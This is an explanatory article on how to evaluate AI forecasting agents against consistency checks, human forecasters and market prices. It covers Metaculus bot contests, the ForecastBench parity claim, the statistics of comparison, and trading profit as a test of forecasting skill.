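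When a model's forecasts contradict each other, a consistent set of forecasts would have scored better whatever happened. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will fail. The two squared errors add up to 0.34 if it holds and 0.74 if it fails. Lowering both forecasts by 10 points, to 60% and 40%, makes them add up to 100% and reduces the total error to 0.32 if the ceasefire holds and 0.72 if it fails. Testers can therefore detect the flaw before the outcome is known.

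Such contradictions are common. In 2024, Metaculus found that even its best bots gave clearly inconsistent answers to logically related questions. Xu and colleagues report that less consistent forecasters tend to have larger errors when their forecasts are compared with actual outcomes.

However, a model can pass this check without any information about the events it forecasts. A model that gives every ceasefire a 50% chance of holding and a 50% chance of failing would pass, as would a program that rescales each pair of answers to add up to 100%. Xu and colleagues therefore treat consistency as a necessary condition at most and advise against ranking models by it.

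Consistency checks can replace some early testing during development. They can show within an hour that a new prompt has made an agent misread thresholds, and leaks can't distort them because they don't use outcomes. They also work for questions about 2040, which can't yet be tested any other way. Resolved questions are still needed to decide which of two consistent models is more accurate.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

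1. Before collecting any forecasts, publish the questions, the score, the rule for missing answers and the smallest difference that would matter. Metaculus warns that once the results are known, it is usually possible to find a scoring method that favours the preferred side.
2. Give both models the same questions at the same time, with the same evidence, number of runs and budget. Record the exact versions and reasoning settings. Then repeat the test in a second scaffold, in case the first one suits one model better.
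3. Group questions that depend on the same event, and use several forecast dates months apart. For a difference of 0.01, plan for somewhere between several hundred and 5,000 questions, depending on how much the score differences vary and how closely the questions are related.
4. Report the average difference on shared questions with a confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole groups and not single questions. Give both the Brier and the logarithmic score, separate results for rare events and long horizons, and the cost per forecast.
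5. If the winner came from a large field, or if its developer used the same questions to improve it, run the comparison again on new questions that are still open.

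## Comparing models with human forecasters and market prices

"AI now forecasts as well as people" can mean three different things:

- **No significant difference.** A test could not tell the two apart. A very small test will nearly always give this result.
- **Equal skill.** Any gap is too small to matter. To support this, a researcher has to say how large a gap would matter and then show that the data rule it out.
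- **Information that the crowd lacks.** Combining the agent's forecasts with the crowd's gives better forecasts than the crowd's alone. An agent that copies the crowd has equal skill but adds nothing, while a less accurate agent can still add something.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus pays people with strong records on its site, called Pros, to answer some of the questions in its bot contests. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, a random sample from each week's list. They had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the teams with its head-to-head score. This is the two-forecaster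 version of its peer score, and it depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts the average score back into probabilities, to show how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, relative to the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Shortfall |
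|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the summer scores. The interval for that season was calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. This p-value means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good.

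Summer has the closest score but a wider interval than spring, so it is the weaker evidence of equality. If 3 points is the smallest gap that matters, neither season rules out a Pro lead of that size. Pooling the two, with more weight on the more precise season, gives a score of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, which still doesn't rule it out. The results support "no significant difference" and come fairly close to supporting equal skill.

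The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of that difference. The further one-point gain by the summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Some of the bots' improvement may have little to do with judgment about the news. The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions. According to Wilson and Bash, numeric and multiple-choice questions were added in the first quarter of 2025, and forecasters answer numeric questions with a probability curve. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots' score rose by 12 points on yes-or-no questions and by 27 on numeric ones, where they overtook the Pros. Several prize winners in the autumn 2025 contest had complained that the standard bot template handled numbers badly, so better code for drawing the curves probably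 explains part of the gain. On yes-or-no questions, the format of most political forecasts, the bots were still 2.5 points behind the Pros in spring 2026. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which the average does not show.

Metaculus notes that its Pros also use language models, so the contest compares AI working alone with people who can use AI. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which access to a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

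### How the choice of team affects the score

A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26. If Metaculus had let every entrant represent AI, the Pros would have won clearly. In the spring contest, the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did steadily worse up to about 50 bots, where scores levelled off. Averaging cancels individual mistakes, but past a certain point each added bot is a weaker forecaster.

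Comparing the best bots with the best people is reasonable, provided the bots are not chosen for lucky results on the questions used in the comparison. Metaculus picks its ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer. In spring, the top ten on all 297 questions included cassi and jonahSingerbot, but laertes and nostreambot replaced them when the Pros' questions were excluded. On the Pros' questions, cassi ranked fourth among the bots and jonahSingerbot sixth, so a team chosen on all 297 questions would have included both partly because they had done well on the questions used in the comparison.

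The method still gives the bot team a smaller advantage, because the questions used to select it come from the same weeks as the Pros' questions. If a war or a market slump shaped the whole season, bots that happened to lean toward the right outcomes would be more likely to make the team and would then benefit again in the comparison. The Pros qualified on their records from earlier years. Nobody could have known in January which ten bots to choose, so a stricter test would pick the team based on the previous season's results.

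#### Why four professionals still beat every bot

Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In summer, they took six, including the first four. Four of the ten Pros therefore beat all 274 bots, even though the teams were almost level that season.

These results are compatible. The gap between the top bot and the team in spring suggests that averaging a bot's forecast with others improves it a lot. Averaging probably helps a Pro less, because each Pro has already seen the other nine Pros' forecasts and comments. Each Pro's forecast therefore partly reflects the group's work, so the individual ranking overstates how well Pros forecast alone.

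The highest score among the 274 bots probably owed a good deal to luck, yet four of the ten human forecasters still beat it. Someone choosing a single forecaster therefore has some reason to prefer a top professional, although Metaculus considers the comparison between teams more rigorous.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest of about fifty questions that runs each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer contest still running, the bot laertes led with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that models could not compete with the best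 people. De Neufville works with Preseen, but compares these placings to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that bots match people.

Rankings based on fifty questions depend a lot on chance. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the people in spring's top ten were also in the summer's top ten as of early July, along with two of the AI systems.

Placings in an open contest also depend on who else enters, and a program that reliably submits forecasts can beat most of the field without being especially accurate. One of Metaculus's own simple bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Many of those entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, below the middle.

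### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on its benchmark. For each leading entrant, it tested the hypothesis that the entrant was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Only values below 0.05 usually count as evidence of a difference.

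Cassi's result is consistent with a near-tie. The other results are more ambiguous, because a p-value of 0.14 is also common when a system is slightly worse and the test is too small to detect the difference.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On database questions, it reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary table, up from only one shortly before. The institute considers the market questions the better test of human-like skill because looking things up helps on database questions.

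It cautioned that the intervals overlap a lot, that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that the evidence is "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledged that the statistical link between those predictions and the present weakens with time.

#### The objection that the human forecasts are two years old

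Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days later, makes that last caveat its main objection. The human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They usually argue in teams and keep revising, and teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered from a database.

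The age of the forecasts matters because the superforecasters and Cassi never answered the same market questions. The benchmark compares each with the market price on its own questions. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the price's by 0.0173. Cassi's margin on its later questions was 0.0220, according to Dominus. That puts Cassi ahead by 0.0047, assuming prices were equally hard to beat in both periods. The comparison understates Cassi's performance if traders have since started using AI and prices have become more accurate, and overstates it if the newer questions come from markets with less informed traders. A change of 0.005 in the market's Brier score would be enough to reverse the order.

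Even without such a shift, the ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two margins are nearly the same. Dominus gives 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' margin and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi's.

Others object that the comparison is unfair to the models. A reader of the October 2025 update by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

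To address the complaint about the age of its superforecasts, the institute has planned a new round for the autumn, which seems not to have appeared yet. Good Judgment already argues that forecasts from another one-off exercise would also become outdated, and asks for a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

#### Many attempts at one target

In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. But one respondent, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, thought that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass the mark by chance.

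Suppose every system is truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error of its score. Each then has about a 16% chance of appearing better. With twenty independent systems, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

The real chance is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Still, the first system's ranking above the superforecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if that system had been named beforehand.

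#### Questions outside the comparison

Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, and that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised systems. Neither the institute's caveats nor Metaculus's intervals support a claim that strong. The claim also doesn't cover conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. People at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, and in a test about a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

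A model that matches the best human forecasters can still be inaccurate on subjects they find hard. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

### Repeating the market price

An agent that sees a market price can match the crowd's accuracy by repeating it, without reading any news.

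The strategy would also work on Metaculus, where the community's combined forecast has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Hiding the Pros' forecasts prevents bots from copying them directly, though a bot can still search for a prediction market on the same event.

On ForecastBench, entrants see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment complains that the parity announcement left this out, and that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently.

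A model's forecasts can correlate highly with market prices without being copied from them. If a market gives an election favourite a 98% chance, a careful forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 98% too. About half of ForecastBench's platform questions have prices this close to certainty, so agreement within half a point is weak evidence of copying. A direct test would be to show an agent a false price and measure how far its forecast moves. The closest available evidence comes from ForecastBench's runs of the same models with and without the price. The models depended on the price. Their typical Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 from always answering 0.5. By Dominus's estimate, submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse.

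Agents with search can look up market prices themselves. The Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system did about as well as the market, and its explanation for the April 2026 forecast stated that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Its similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had information the market lacked. The superforecasters were more confident before the September 2025 meeting, when they put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but the difference in Brier score between 100% and 92% is only 0.0064, and one meeting can't show whether such confidence was justified.

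#### The 442 entrants that did worse than the price

In August 2026 Dominus recalculated the scores of 527 ForecastBench entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, and compared each score with the market price's score on the same questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. The correction is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results.

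The comparison uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, but the entrants saw a price ten days older, so the method doesn't quite show that the 442 lost to the price "they were handed", as Dominus writes. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. An entrant that copied the older price would therefore appear to lose to the market by 0.0076. Some of the 527 also appear to be runs in which the benchmark deliberately withheld the price.

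When Dominus asked about this choice, the institute replied that the newer price is the right standard for systems with tools, since they can look it up. That is reasonable for agents that search, but it doesn't support the claim about the price the systems were given. A rougher comparison in the same analysis does address that claim. Of 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the newer price. Even against the older price, which was in their prompts and is the easier standard, 204 entries (about three-quarters) scored no better.

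There are two reasons to doubt the finding that nobody beat the market:

- The correction demands a lot from a lone winner. To pass on its own among 527 entrants, a system needs a p-value below about 0.0001. Dominus estimated the p-values by redrawing each entrant's questions at random 2,000 times, which can't produce a value below 0.0005. At least six entrants would have had to reach that minimum together for any to pass.
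- The older price would have been easier to beat. Judged against it, the margins of the best forecasters would grow by roughly 0.0076.

However, the method redraws questions one at a time, which treats them as independent even though many depend on the same events. This makes the intervals too narrow and probably inflates the count of 442.

Dominus also tests Cassi and the superforecasters without the correction, because other people had already named them. Both then beat the market price, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' result is more convincing despite its higher p-value. The institute chose them as its benchmark before any question resolved, so skipping the correction is justified. Skipping it is harder to justify for Cassi, because the institute named that system in July after seeing it at the top of the table, and most of the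 August data were the same as July's.

### Information that the price lacks

A simple calculation shows when an agent adds something to the price. Let A be the agent's Brier score, M the market's, and D the average squared gap between their forecasts. As with averaging several runs of one agent, the score of the halfway forecast is the mean of the two scores minus their variance:

Brier score of the average = (A + M) / 2 − D / 4

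This is better than the market's score exactly when

D > 2 × (A − M)

Suppose the market has a Brier score of 0.110 and the agent has 0.125, where lower is better. The average of their forecasts beats the market if D, the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, is more than 0.03, which is a typical gap of about 17 percentage points. An agent that is clearly worse than the market can therefore still improve the market's forecasts when the two are averaged, provided that it disagrees with the market often enough and makes different mistakes. An agent that copies the market price has a gap of zero, so averaging the two changes nothing.

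Alur and colleagues backtested the AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system of ten agents and a supervisor, on questions from heavily traded markets. The system alone did worse than the market price, but combining the two did better than the price alone, which suggests that the system adds information the price doesn't reflect.

Because the questions had already resolved, search results could leak outcomes that the market didn't know at the time, and even a few leaks would make the combination look better than the price. Metaculus reports that the researchers found later information in 1.65% of search results. Their live test avoids this problem, but they consider its 64 markets too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the price's.

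The same system's comparison with people has similar limits. In another backtest, on two rounds of ForecastBench questions, it scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The system's score includes the final correction that pushes forecasts away from 0.5. The superforecasters' score doesn't, even though Alur and colleagues found that the same correction improves human forecasts too. The Center for AI Safety's 2024 claim had the same flaw. Its program scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd, but it scored 0.0999 before a correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts.

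Some markets' prices are harder to beat than others, as the Polymarket prices in Cao and colleagues' live test suggest. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An agent that recognises such a bias could forecast better than the crowd in those areas without knowing more about the news.

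### Is profit a better test?

Trading looks like a stricter test than a benchmark. Nobody can leak the outcome of an open market, and an agent that repeats the price makes no money. In an ideal market, though, profit measures almost the same thing as a logarithmic score. Suppose a trader divides all their money between Yes and No in proportion to their own probabilities, a strategy called Kelly betting. If there are no fees and the price doesn't move, each bet multiplies their money by

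trader's probability for what happened / market's probability for what happened

Metaculus's head-to-head score, with the market as the opponent, is 100 times the logarithm of this ratio. An average lead of one point per question means growth of about 1% per bet. Real markets add costs and constraints that have little to do with forecasting.

#### One bet on British growth

The prices in this example are invented. On 1 July, contracts on the GDP question last traded at 30 cents for Yes, which implies a price of 70 cents for No. An agent forecasts an 80% chance of No. In theory, buying 1,000 No contracts at 70 cents would bring an expected profit of $100.

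The agent has to buy at the prices sellers are asking, which can differ from the last traded price. Sellers offer 500 contracts at 72 cents, another 500 at 76 cents, and the rest at 81 cents. A fee of 1.5 cents per contract raises these prices to 73.5, 77.5 and 82.5 cents. The last price is higher than the agent's estimate of a contract's value, so it buys only the first 1,000 contracts, for $755.

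If the answer is No, the agent makes $245, and if it is Yes, it loses $755. Its expected profit is

0.8 × $245 − 0.2 × $755 = $45

Fees and the shortage of sellers have reduced the paper profit by more than half. A larger bet would earn nothing extra, so an agent can have insight into a thinly traded question and still make very little from it. A simulation that uses the last traded price would account for neither the fees nor the shortage of sellers.

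The agent's profit also depends on timing. Its $755 is tied up until the ONS publishes on 13 August, unless it sells early. If other traders read the same news an hour earlier and push No up to 80 cents, the agent has no bet worth making, although its forecast is just as good. The agent could also sell before August if the price rises, and so profit from predicting other traders without waiting for the growth figure.

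The ONS reported 0.4% growth, so the agent would have won its $245. That proves little. If the market had been right and the chance of No was only 70%, the bet would have lost $55 on average but still paid off seven times in ten. If the agent is right, the standard deviation of the result is $400, nearly nine times the expected profit. By the same formula as for comparing two models, the number of independent bets needed for an 80% chance of detecting the edge is

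(2.8 × $400 / $45)² ≈ 620

#### What a profit leaves out

Profit is a poor way to rank forecasters in general, although it is a good test of whether an agent can exploit a particular market. An agent that agrees with an accurate market on every question earns nothing, even though its forecasts would be very useful to someone without access to the market. An agent that forecasts most things badly can still profit by betting only in a niche it forecasts well. Traders can also make money without forecasting at all, for example by buying Yes on one site and No on another when the two prices add up to less than a dollar.

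A start-up that reports trading profits is also an interested party, since it may be selling forecasts or looking for investors. A company whose bot loses money has no reason to announce the loss.

Selection of this kind can make luck look like skill. A trader with no edge who makes fair bets has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of multiplying their money a hundredfold. Among 10,000 such traders, up to about 100 could do it, and the public would hear about those traders rather than the rest. To assess a claimed profit, an outsider would need the time, price and fee of every trade in every account the company has run, including closed accounts.
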